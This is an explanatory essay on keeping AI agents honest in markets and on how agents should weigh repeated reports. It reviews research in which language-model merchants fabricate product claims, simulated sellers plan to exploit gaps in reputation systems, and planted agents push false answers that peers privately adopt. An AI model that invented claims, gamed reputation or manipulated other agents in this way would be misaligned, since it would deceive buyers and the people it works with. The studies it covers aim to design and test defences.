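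An agent should discount a verified one-star review less than a verified five-star one. Bought reviews can dilute complaints but can't remove them. If 10% of a product's honest reviews give one star, and bought five-star reviews make up 40% of the total, the one-star share falls to 6%, but an agent can still read the complaints. On Amazon, the one-star reviews that followed a buying campaign focused more on product quality.

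## Job applications and sales claims when words cost nothing

A seller who buys a verified review loses roughly the cost of the product, but a claim in the seller's own words costs nothing extra. Language models have made good writing take almost no effort. On a freelance job site, this removed the small effort that had kept applications informative. In a simulated shop, researchers penalized false product claims.

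### What a tailored proposal used to show

Employers on Freelancer.com post small jobs, such as building a web page, and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Before language models, a freelancer could paste the same text into every application or spend a minute or two responding to the particular job. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined what that effort told employers and what happened when software could imitate it. Employers need some way to choose quickly, because they get around 60 applications within a few minutes, as Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

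The data cover 2.7 million applications to 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Freelancer.com added its own proposal-writing tool in April 2023.

Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a freelancer's first click on a job post and the submission of the application. They had usable times, between four seconds and 12 minutes, for about 70% of applications. Before ChatGPT, the average was 1.47 minutes. Employers see only the proposal, not the time spent on it, so the researchers had a language model grade each proposal on nine criteria, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five criteria concerned tailoring, such as whether the writer understood the goal of the job, and four concerned general qualities, such as clear English. Tailoring counted double, but received no points if the text was nearly identical to another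 proposal from the same person. The final score ran from 0 to 18.

Before ChatGPT, a given freelancer's proposals scored higher when they took longer to write. Among freelancers who got the job, a score three points higher (about one standard deviation) went with a 5-percentage-point higher chance of finishing it with a five-star rating. Much of that link disappeared when comparing people who had spent equal time, which suggests that proposals were informative largely because they revealed effort. Employers responded to tailoring but not measurably to general writing quality.

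### What changed after ChatGPT

The table compares applications from before ChatGPT with those from after 26 March 2024. All of these figures are measured.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in five-star completion per three points of score | 5 points | 0 |
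| Rise in five-star completion per doubling of time spent | 3.5 points | 3.2 points |

Proposals written with the site's own tool scored 11.9 on average, and those that applicants spent more time on tended to score lower. Effort still predicted good work after ChatGPT's release, but employers could no longer judge it from the proposal. The site could show employers how long each applicant had spent, but applicants might then leave the page open to inflate their times.

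Employers gave proposals less weight but did not ignore them. Because scores had become more spread out, the weight per point fell by nearly two-thirds. Even that may have been too much weight, since the score no longer predicted success among the 1,659 later hires in this comparison. But employers who hire someone with a weak proposal often have another reason to do so, which can hide a link between proposals and ability.

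The average job also attracted more applications after ChatGPT, 63 compared with 29 before, so AI writing may not explain the whole shift in employers' behaviour. The evidence that AI writing raised the scores is stronger, because the same freelancers' scores jumped when the site introduced its tool.

### Who gets the job in the simulation

These records can't directly show whether employers began hiring less able people. To estimate that, Galdin and Silbert built a model in the tradition of Spence, in which abler freelancers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. They used each freelancer's price and time spent before ChatGPT to infer the freelancer's ability and cost of doing the job. They then simulated the same market with uninformative proposals, so that employers had to choose by price and visible facts such as reputation and country.

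In the simulation, employers hired freelancers from the most able fifth 19% less often and those from the least able fifth 14% more often. The average winning price fell by 5%, from $108 to $103. Able freelancers with high costs fared worst. They were hired 24% less often because they couldn't show their ability or compete on price. Freelancers' total gains fell by 4%, while employers came out slightly ahead because lower prices more than made up for less able hires.

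The 19% and 14% shifts are predictions for an extreme case in which proposals become useless and nothing else changes. In the real market, employers still gave proposals some weight. Stafford, in *When trusted signals collapse*, instead describes the shifts as changes that followed the arrival of language models.

A second study of Freelancer.com, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), also concluded that cover letters had become less informative, but found no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages. The matching result is compatible with the simulation, where the share of jobs filled fell by only 1.5%, and who gets the work can change even when the total is stable. The wage result fits the simulation less well. Cui, Dias and Ye suggest that effects could be worse in markets with fewer credible alternatives to the cover letter. Galdin and Silbert's estimates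 suggest that those alternatives are weak even on Freelancer.com, where visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability.

### A penalty that runs on complaints

An employer who distrusts proposals can only discount them, but a marketplace operator can also make false claims expensive. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language-model merchants that wrote product listings. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true attributes, and could add other claims. The researchers counted an added claim as fabricated if it didn't appear in the product's full record, which they hid from both the merchant and the platform.

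Telling merchants to be honest did little to stop them from making up claims when the prompt also urged them to beat their competitors. Across six different honesty instructions, between 43% and 93% of the claims they added were still fabricated, depending on the model and the wording. When language-model shoppers chose between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, they picked the false one at least 80% of the time.

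The platform never learns which claims are false, but it does receive complaints. Some come from misled customers and some from satisfied customers who complain by mistake. Each round, the platform compares a merchant's complaint rate with a tolerance set a little above the usual rate of mistaken complaints. If the rate is higher, the merchant's rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by

penalty = c × (1 + λ × rating) × (complaint rate − tolerance)

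where c sets the overall severity. Below the tolerance there is no penalty, and ratings recover gradually over time. A lower rating means fewer sales.

The factor λ makes the penalty harsher for trusted merchants, on the assumption that customers scrutinize them less and so complain less often when misled. Yang and colleagues used a λ of about 3.6 and a tolerance of about 7.5%. Suppose c is 0.5 and 17.5% of a merchant's customers complain. A five-star merchant then loses 0.5 × 4.6 × 0.1 = 0.23, or about 1.2 stars, while a 2.5-star merchant loses 0.7 stars. An honest merchant loses nothing if 5% of customers complain by mistake, because that is below the tolerance.

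With that tolerance, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule. They kept 89% without the tolerance, and between 91% and 96% under four other penalty schemes.

The platform needs to know something about how customers complain, but not the truth about any product. It estimates the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, assuming that they are honest. This is risky in a market full of merchants that fabricate most of what they add. The value of λ is also an assumption, because the platform can't tell from complaints how many misled customers stay silent.

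Complaints also take little effort to fake. An honest merchant with 1,000 sales and 50 mistaken complaints would reach the tolerance after a rival filed 25 fake ones. The experiments didn't include such rivals. As with negative reviews, accepting complaints only from verified buyers would make this attack more expensive.

### What made the merchants stop

The penalty alone barely changed what merchants wrote. They became more honest only when a program also added a note to a merchant's prompt after its rating fell. The note said that the merchant's rating and sales had dropped because of whatever it had changed in its last listing, and included an instruction to reverse that change, but no mention of honesty. Merchants tended to resume lying once their ratings recovered, so a second version kept the note in the prompt for the rest of the run.

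To find out what caused the improvement, the researchers gave other merchants a placebo note of about the same length at the same moments. It contained only a request to review the listing's organization and wording. The table shows results for the version with the lasting reminder.

| Comparison | Fall in fabrication (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Placebo instead of no note, both without a penalty | −4 to 2 |
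| Penalty instead of no penalty, both with the placebo | about 0 |
| Penalty and real note instead of placebo alone | 57 and 62 (open models), 17 and 34 (closed models) |

The open models were Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the closed models were GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stronger models have since replaced all four.

The placebo shows that extra text or a prompt to reflect isn't enough to make merchants honest. It doesn't show whether they were protecting their sales or obeying the note, because no merchant received the real note without first losing reputation. Yang and colleagues favour self-interest, pointing out that merchants under the penalty usually explained their changes by saying that one of their own claims had hurt them. But the merchants had just read that in the note. The researchers also tried putting the rule itself in every prompt, with a warning that unsupported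 claims lead to complaints and lost buyers. Fabrication stayed near 50%, compared with 6% to 31% with the real note. That comparison doesn't settle the matter either, since only the note included an instruction to undo something.

Whoever runs the merchant controls its prompt and has a reason to add such a note only if lying loses more sales than it wins. The penalty can still protect buyers from a merchant that keeps lying, because fewer people buy from it as its rating falls.

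Yang and colleagues also told merchants that the platform allowed a small rate of complaints, and instructed them to lie just enough to stay below it. Instead, between 47% and 77% of the merchants' claims were false, and their ratings collapsed. A merchant that calculated perfectly would have avoided the penalty while misleading about 2% of buyers, or about 9% if only 30% of misled buyers complained. More capable models may come closer to that strategy.

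### Sellers that plan to leave

Reputation gives a seller little reason to be honest about its last sale. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found negative feedback on eBay rises by 44% before sellers leave. The paper's own simulated market had ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, trading for ten rounds. Sellers could describe a low-quality product as high-quality, and buyers learned its true quality after paying. Before sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans.

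| Weakness in the reputation system | Sellers planning to exploit it |
|---|---|
| No future sales to lose after the final round | 100% |
| A new identity erases a bad record | 63% |
| New sellers have no ratings yet | 43% |
| Good ratings from small sales can support a large fraud | 23% |
| Bad ratings take time to appear | 16% |

The sellers' actions were milder. They misdescribed about 46 of the 357 products sold in an average run, or 13%. Yet a seller interested only in profit would have lied about every product from the first round, because buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, and bad ratings did not reduce sales. The experiment shows that GPT-4o can plan around a reputation system, but is a poor test of whether reputation works when buyers can go elsewhere.

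In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. Misdescribed sales fell to 14 out of 462, or 3%. Deposits also worked well when the researchers told sellers that platform fees had risen or that they were in debt, with at most one misdescribed sale per run on average. When sellers faced a price war, deposits made little difference, with an average of 8.0 misdescribed sales per run compared with 9.8 without deposits. Each average covers only five runs, and results varied widely between runs.

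### How large a deposit has to be

A high-quality product in this market costs $4 to make and sells for $8, so an honest seller earns $4. A low-quality one costs $2 and also sells for $8 if the buyer believes the lie, which earns the seller $6. The extra gain from lying is $2. If honest sellers never lose their deposits, lying is unprofitable when

deposit > extra gain / chance of detection

Lei and colleagues set the deposit at $8, which is enough to deter lying if buyers successfully challenge more than a quarter of lies. A buyer pays $1 to challenge a claim and wins the $8 if it proves false, so a challenge is worth making whenever the buyer thinks the chance of a lie is greater than one in eight.

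Real adjudicators make mistakes. If some honest sellers lose their deposits, the formula has to subtract the chance of a wrongful loss from the chance of detection. The table assumes that 1% of honest sellers lose their deposits.

| Chance of detecting a lie | Deposit needed, no mistakes | Deposit needed, 1% mistakes | Honest seller's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4 | $4.08 | $0.04 |
| 25% | $8 | $8.33 | $0.08 |
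| 10% | $20 | $22.22 | $0.22 |
| 2% | $100 | $200 | $2.00 |

A larger deposit can make up for weak detection, but at 2% detection the honest seller loses half of their $4 profit to mistakes. Improving detection would then be better than raising the deposit further.

The gain from a lie also includes whatever else the lie makes possible, such as extra sales. Each seller in the simulation had $18 a round for production, enough for four good products or nine bad ones. Four honest sales earn $16, while nine successful lies earn $54. Assuming deposits don't come out of the same budget, an $8 deposit on each product deters lying only if buyers catch more than half the lies. At a 25% detection rate, the deposit would have to be about $17.

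Sellers could also choose not to post a deposit. A liar would then keep the whole $6, unless buyers refused to believe claims made without a deposit. Honest sellers get their deposit back, so posting one costs them little. A shopping agent therefore has good reason to discount a claim when the seller could have posted a deposit and didn't.

### When there is nobody to punish

Deposits also partly answer an objection about identity. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that reputation works on people because they persist, remember punishment and can't easily become someone else. A language-model agent combines a model, a prompt, a memory and a set of tools, and its operator can replace any of them. An operator can put a different model behind a well-rated name, or abandon a badly rated name and start again. Someone else can copy a trusted agent, alter it and benefit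 from the resemblance.

The merchants' behaviour partly supports this. They hardly reacted to losing reputation without the note, and they relapsed when the note disappeared. But a rating can work even if the agent learns nothing from it. It steers buyers away, so the owner loses income and can respond by changing the prompt or the model. Because an agent's parts can be replaced, it is easier to correct as well as harder to punish. The owner must not be able to escape the loss by opening a new account. A market can prevent this by distrusting every newcomer, though that also hurts honest ones.

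Hu and colleagues would prefer to tie an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact configuration and reset its reputation whenever that configuration changes. This would stop an operator from giving a new model an old model's rating. It could also leave honest agents that are updated often with almost no track record.

A deposit doesn't depend on a lasting identity, because the owner hands over the money before the agent makes its claim. The owner can't recover the money by disappearing, provided that it stays locked until someone has had time to check the claim. The deposit also covers whatever the agent does, whichever model is running. Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make new identities unprofitable, but they regard this as economic regulation, not reputation. That distinction matters less than the amount at stake to a receiver deciding how much to believe.

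Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applies similar reasoning to agents that advertise their skills to other agents. Mittal proposes discouraging exaggeration with test tasks, stakes that agents put on their own claims, and outside evaluators who post bonds behind their reports. The argument rests on theory and a toy simulation, and Mittal concedes that the scheme may fail where identities don't persist or nobody can build a credible test.

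*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a deposit system for agents. A provider puts money in a reserve and registers a promise that a program can check, for example that its agent will email only one address. A user who suspects a violation posts a bond and files a challenge, and receives a fixed payout if the records prove the violation. But the initial reserve only has to cover one payout, and later claims wait until there is more money. If the same failure hit 100 users at once, 99 might be left waiting. A user should therefore check both how large the reserve is and how many promises it backs.

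Guarantees can cover ordinary bad work too. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a standard under which the customer's fee stays in escrow until the work passes an evaluation. If the agent will handle the customer's money, the provider also posts collateral, and the customer can buy cover from an underwriter. Underwriters would have to estimate how often agents fail, but Hu and colleagues note that the actuarial methods for this don't yet exist.

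The owner of an AI agent can be legally liable without paying a deposit in advance. Companies, like AI agents, have no bodies, but their reputations matter to shareholders and managers, who can lose money or jobs. Hu and colleagues agree that holding the operator responsible works for today's commercial services. They expect it to work less well as agents delegate to other agents, and to fail when an agent has no owner. They discuss a proposal from Arbel, Goldstein and Salib to create companies that people own and AI systems run. These companies could hold property and be sued. A victim could still collect only what the company owned, so a receiver would again need to know how much the company could lose.

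All these remedies work only if someone can establish that a claim was false. Someone can check a log to see whether an agent emailed the wrong address, and a laboratory can test whether a jacket is waterproof. But a deposit won't make a seller more careful about calling its headphones "a popular choice", because no buyer could prove that they weren't.

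## Many agents repeating one source

When nobody can check a claim directly, an agent may look at how many others agree with it. Suppose ten analysts predict that a company will default on its debts. If each used a different source, such as the audited accounts, payment records from the company's bank or interviews with suppliers, their agreement is strong evidence. If all ten read the same credit-rating report, their agreement may be worth little more than that report, even though the predictions can look identical in both cases.

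This can happen without any dishonesty. A program that coordinates language-model agents may give one document to ten of them, or pass one agent's summary to the next, and then count every answer as separate evidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls the original document or observation behind a report its evidence root, and proposes a test for whether a further report adds anything:

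I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Here Θ is the answer to the question, R is the set of reports the receiver already holds, and Z is the new report. The mutual information I is how much seeing Z would reduce the receiver's remaining uncertainty about Θ, on average. If it is zero, the new report adds nothing, and Bara calls the report an epistemic Sybil, after the attack in which one party poses as many. The test does not depend on who sent the report or how they worded it. A translated summary from a new agent adds nothing if the receiver already has the original, but a second observation from the same agent may add a lot.

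### Two reports that look the same

Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds and each report is right 70% of the time. Two reports arrive, and both are "yes".

If the second report is a copy of the first, the receiver sees two yeses whenever the first report is "yes". That happens with probability 0.7 if the answer is yes and 0.3 if it is no, so the receiver should be 70% confident that the answer is yes. If the reports are independent, the probability of two yeses is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if the answer is yes and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it is no, so the receiver's confidence should be 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84.5%.

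The correct answer is 70% if the reports are copies and 84.5% if they are independent, but a rule that uses only the reports gets the same input in both cases and so must give the same answer. The best compromise is 77.2%, which is 7.2 percentage points too high for copies and 7.2 too low for independent reports. Bara proves that choosing an answer at random does no better, because the average error is still at least 7.2 points in one of the two cases. This limit holds even if the receiver knows how accurate each report is.

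Knowing how common copying is helps the receiver. If half of all such pairs are copies, a receiver who sees two yeses should believe "yes" with a probability of 75%. This is right on average over many pairs, but too high for every copied pair and too low for every independent one. To do better, the receiver needs information about where the reports came from.

### How much a second reading adds

Several reports that share a source can still be worth more than one, though readers can't get more information from the source than it contains. Two people who read the same long document may notice different things, and one may avoid a mistake that the other makes.

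Suppose a document estimates some quantity, such as a company's revenue, and m agents each read it and report a figure. The document's own error has variance S. Each reader adds a separate error with variance E. Averaging the reports reduces the readers' errors but leaves the document's error untouched, so the variance of the average is

S + E/m

If each agent had instead read a different document with its own independent error, the variance would be (S + E)/m. The effective number of reports is the number of these fully independent reports that would give an equally accurate average. Call it k. Then (S + E)/k = S + E/m. Dividing both sides by S + E, and writing r for S/(S + E), gives 1/k = r + (1 − r)/m, or

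k = m / (1 + r(m − 1))

Here r is the correlation between the errors of any two reports, and k is the number of independent reports that the m reports are worth. If r is 0, k equals m, and if r is 1, k is 1. For values of r in between, k cannot exceed 1/r, however many agents read the document.

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for interviews with people from the same household or village. It is exact when errors are normally distributed and every pair of reports is equally correlated. For yes-or-no reports it is approximate. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what three agreeing yes-or-no reports from one source are worth when each report is right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3 they count as 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88. At 0.6 they count as 1.27, and the formula gives 1.36.

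### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested the discount with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of invented companies, so it could not know the answers from its training. A memo might list one division that earned 200, a second that earned 60% as much, and a third that grew by 10% from 150, and the model had to work out the total of 485. Each memo was somewhat wrong about the company's true revenue, and the model often made its own mistakes.

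On 100 practice companies, the variance of the memos' errors was 2,519 and the variance of the model's reading errors was 5,108. That makes r equal to 2,519/7,627, or 0.33, so 32 readings of one memo should count as

32 / (1 + 0.33 × 31) = 2.8

Bara then compared rules for combining the readings on 300 other companies. Each rule produced an estimate and an interval that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The table shows each rule's coverage, the percentage of intervals that actually contained the true revenue, as the number of readings rose from 1 to 32. The last column divides the typical error by the rule's estimated uncertainty, so a figure well above 1 means overconfidence.

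| How the rule treats readings of one memo | Coverage | Error relative to stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As independent | falls from 0.940 to 0.263 | rises from 0.96 to 5.47 |
| As sharing a source | 0.850 to 0.940 | below 1.46 |
| As sharing a source and reading errors | 0.940 to 0.953 | 0.95 to 0.96 |

With 32 readings, the first rule's stated margin of error for the revenue was about 30 either way, but its typical error was more than 80.

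The second rule knew that the readings came from one memo but was still somewhat overconfident, because the same model tends to make the same mistake each time it reads the same memo. On the practice companies, about 72% of the variance in reading errors was common to all readings of a memo. This shared part behaves like an error in the memo itself, since averaging cannot remove it. The correlation becomes

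r = (2,519 + 0.719 × 5,108) / 7,627 = 0.81

and 32 readings count as about 1.2. The next table gives the effective number of reports for each value of r.

| Readings of one memo | r = 0.33 | r = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Across the 300 test companies, averaging 32 readings instead of using one reduced the variance of the error from 9,177 to 7,510. The ratio is 1.22, almost exactly what the formula predicts. Bara decided to try the third rule only after seeing the second one fall short, but estimated its settings from the practice companies alone.

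To confirm that the number of readings wasn't itself the problem, Bara also held the readings at 16 and varied the number of memos. With one memo, coverage was 0.400 for the rule that assumed independence and 0.860 for the rule that accounted for the source. With 16 memos, coverage was 0.927 for both.

These values of r come from one small model and one kind of synthetic memo, so they shouldn't be applied to other agents. A more careful reader would not necessarily have a lower r, since a model that never made a mistake would give the same figure every time. Its r would be 1, and a second reading would add no information. Bara also tried a larger model but could not use it, because it had no setting for the randomness of its answers and so could not produce separate readings.

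### Looking for copies in the wording

A common shortcut is to merge reports that look alike. Bara tested a version that turns each report's written explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, groups explanations whose numbers are close, and counts each group once.

For each of 200 companies, Bara collected four reports, based either on one memo or on four different ones. A program then replaced the reports' explanations with stock text, using either similar or varied wording across the four, and left the estimates unchanged. Varying the wording raised the average number of groups by 1.4. Using four memos instead of one raised it by 0.04, which could have been chance. Bara also tried every possible cut-off for how similar two explanations had to be to count as one group. At each cut-off, the method either merged at least 85% of the pairs from different memos with similar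 wording, or separated at least 85% of the pairs from the same memo with varied wording.

The test was deliberately harsh because the stock text contained no trace of the memo behind it, and real copies often contain such traces. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so lacked many copies' partners. The researchers labelled 150 of the matched pairs with the help of an AI assistant. Of these, 52 were copies of the same news-agency story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, and 31 were other kinds of reuse, such as syndicated columns and press releases. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices.

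Matching text in this way caught 92% of lightly edited copies but none of the 600 that language models had reworded. Metales and colleagues therefore compared names, dates, numbers and quotations. Someone who rewrites an article usually keeps these details, while a reporter who covers the same event separately tends to find new ones. They treated an article as a copy if more than 60% of its details also appeared in the earlier article. This caught 91% of one model's rewrites, and 74% when they told the model to add invented details. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it recognized only 11 of 63 articles that journalists had based on the same source as another outlet's article, because the journalists had usually added details of their own.

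So wording and content can reveal many copies. Bara's proof rules out only a method that works in every case. But the cases where checks of wording and content fail are often the ones a careful manipulator would choose.

### What models do with copies

Metales and colleagues also asked four language models, none of them current, whether claims about invented people were true. The models had no background knowledge of these people, so they could judge the claims only from the reports. The table shows how often they accepted false claims.

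| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| The same, with a note that all reprint one story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Three reprints were far more convincing than one report to the two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, and telling them about the reprinting made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted when told. Three reprints of a story provide the same evidence as the story itself, so it should have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did with a single report. Instead it accepted none, and it rejected true claims as well.

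Removing copies before the model sees them reduces this problem. The researchers inserted claims into about 15,000 real articles, ran both copy detectors, and showed the model only the earliest report in each group of copies. Phi4's acceptance of false claims fell from between 57% and 67% to 9% when the copies were near-identical, 14% when they were reworded, and 34% when they also contained invented details. Its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of false claims fell by a similar amount, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

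Accepting any claim that appears in two separate groups worked badly. If a detector catches each copy 92% of the time, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) that at least one of ten copies passes for a second source. An attacker can raise that chance by sending more copies. The rule also rejects every true claim that has only one source.

Shao and colleagues tested a milder instruction, to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. They gave models six yes-or-no reports, three from each of two sources, and told them exactly how accurate and correlated the reports were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, two recent models, gave almost exactly the right answers without any instruction. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave too much weight to agreeing reports. The table shows Haiku's errors, measured as the average squared difference between its belief and the correct one.

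| Correlation between a source's reports | Right weight for three that agree | Haiku's weight | Haiku's error | Error when told to count once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.9 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.9 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

The instruction to count the reports once nearly eliminated Haiku's error when the reports were copies, but tripled it when they were independent. Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly. They did 0.044 worse when the reports were independent and no better when they were copies, because they had already been giving copies the right weight. The instruction therefore suits a receiver that tends to overcount and gets mostly copies, but it makes a receiver that can already weigh dependence discard information.

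Real reports rarely come with a stated correlation. When the researchers described the dependence only in words, Opus came within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 435. When they had the numbers, both models did so in all 998. Nobody could be exact every time without the numbers, but Opus also tended to overcount. At a correlation of 0.3, it gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 instead of 1.70.

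Some models hardly respond to whether reports are independent. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, asked 13 models to choose between conflicting reports, and varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol chose almost entirely by which source had been more reliable in the past. The choices had no correct answer, so the figures show only what each model relied on. Models also didn't always use the clues they noticed. Qwen3.8-27B could nearly always identify the source with the better record, but swapping the two records left its choices unchanged.

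Training can teach a model to take account of where information came from. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models on invented reports with explicit links showing which ones merely passed on an earlier observation. The training rewarded a model for keeping its belief unchanged after a relayed report, and for moving it by the right amount after a new observation, however many relays came before. The method depends on someone supplying the links. After ordinary training on correct answers, eight relays of one observation moved the first model's belief by the equivalent of a shift from 50% to 73%. With the new method, the equivalent shift was from 50% to 52%. Errors in responding to new evidence also fell, by 41% to 44% in the two models, so the models had not simply learned to ignore all reports.

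### Planted speakers

Repetition can also be deliberate. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) set up discussions among ten language-model agents and planted speakers who kept asserting the same false answer. The painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Amsterdam, but in one discussion the planted speakers insisted he was born in Orchies, France.

Each agent spoke once per round for 16 rounds, and all ten ran on the same model. The researchers used six models and 143 questions, chosen so that a model would often know the answer and almost never give the false one unprompted. After every round, they asked each ordinary agent for its answer in a separate call that the other agents couldn't see. Another model labelled these private answers and the public messages. "Belief" in this study means the private answer, since the researchers didn't examine the models' internal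 workings.

Without planted speakers, only 0.6% of ordinary agents ended with the false answer. One planted speaker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%.

Much of the damage did not show in the discussion. With three planted speakers, ordinary agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Agents who privately held the false answer often hedged or talked about something else. One wrote that it was "wondering if there's a specific reason" why people disagreed about Amsterdam and Orchies, after privately settling on Orchies. In conformity studies, by contrast, people more often agree with the group in public while privately keeping their own view.

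The private question asked for an answer based on the agent's knowledge and the discussion, so an agent might just have been summarizing what others had said. To test this, the researchers used the saved discussions and asked the agents for their own view. The share of agents giving the false answer at the end fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. Hiding which earlier messages were the agent's own made almost no further difference, so the agents weren't merely trying to be consistent with what they had already said.

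A larger group gave little protection. An ordinary agent paired with one planted speaker ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time. In a group with nine ordinary agents, the rate on the same questions was 39.3%, and the difference could have been due to chance. Yet the planted speaker wrote only a tenth of the messages in the group, compared with half in the pair.

One likely reason is that agents who had changed their minds began to persuade the others. With three planted speakers, an agent's chance of adopting the false answer in a given round was 9% if no other ordinary agent held it, and 66% if five or more did. Some of that rise is probably because some false answers are easier to believe and would win over many agents anyway. But the agents who had changed their minds had no new evidence and were repeating what the planted speakers had told them, so the others should not have counted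 them as additional sources.

Agents that still held the right answer rejected the false one in only 62% of their turns. Greater factual knowledge did not protect agents either. HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B each answered 85% of one question set correctly before the discussion. With three planted speakers, HY3's agents ended with the false answer on 25% of the questions they had initially answered correctly, and GPT-OSS-120B's agents did so on 80%.

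The simplest defence is to record what each agent thinks before it hears from the others. Before the discussions began, only 0.2% of the private answers matched the false answer the planted speakers later pushed. About 80% of the eventual damage had occurred by the fourth round, so checking private answers only at the end would be too late. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related test of whether an agent would have voted differently without its neighbours' messages. Votes that depend on those messages get less weight, which gives an effective number of votes, much like the effective number of reports.

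Private first answers work well only if the agents already know enough. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), each agent saw only part of a story, so none could work out what had happened without the others' messages. But when the agents ran on Grok-4.5, the best of three models when no agent was deceptive, a single deceptive agent reduced the share of groups in which a majority found the truth by 79 percentage points.

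Mixing different models may help. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) found that adding an honest agent from another model family reduced the damage from a hostile agent in every setting tested. The benefit is limited because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared mistakes were more common between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Agreement among five different models is therefore probably stronger evidence than agreement among five copies of one model, but weaker than agreement among five independent experts.

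### What a record of origin can't show

A complete and honest record of a report's provenance, meaning where it came from and what it was derived from, would solve Bara's two-report problem. Agents could produce such records as they work. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that read the same feed and often accepted the same rumour. More than half still accepted it after a majority vote, or after review by a judge that could see the original material. The paper proposes recording which pieces of evidence support each conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that agents record what changed each belief and block changes that rest on weak evidence, but they have not yet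 tested the system.

Senders can fake provenance records. If independent evidence gets more weight, an agent that copied its report has a reason to hide the copying, and one party can write several documents and present them as independent originals. A claim about provenance is then another cheap signal, and it deserves weight only if the sender would lose something when it proved false. Bara considers it an open problem to design a system in which nobody gains by lying about provenance.

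A false record can also discredit honest reports. When Metales and colleagues labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of the claim fell from 100% to 36%. Someone could use that label to suppress a true story. Falsely labelling copies as independent did not significantly raise any of the four models' acceptance.

Some senders have good reasons to keep their sources secret. A journalist, for example, may want to show that two reports come from different people without naming either. Bara suggests that cryptography could let a sender prove that two reports share no recorded source without revealing the sources.

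Even a complete and honest record cannot rule out a common cause that nobody recorded. Two surveys may sample the same unrepresentative group, and the same weather may disturb two separate sensors. Two outlets can also agree on a lie without either copying the other. Metales and colleagues found no defence against this. In their simulation, phi4 accepted 60% of such lies, whether or not the system removed copies.

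For language models, the common cause may be the model itself. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that if agents see a problem only through the same internal representation, no statistic computed from their answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one, though outside evidence can. In his experiment, Bara estimated the correlation at 0.33 based on which memo each report came from, and at 0.81 after also accounting for the model's tendency to repeat its own mistakes. Bara could measure that tendency only by comparing the model's answers with figures known to be correct.

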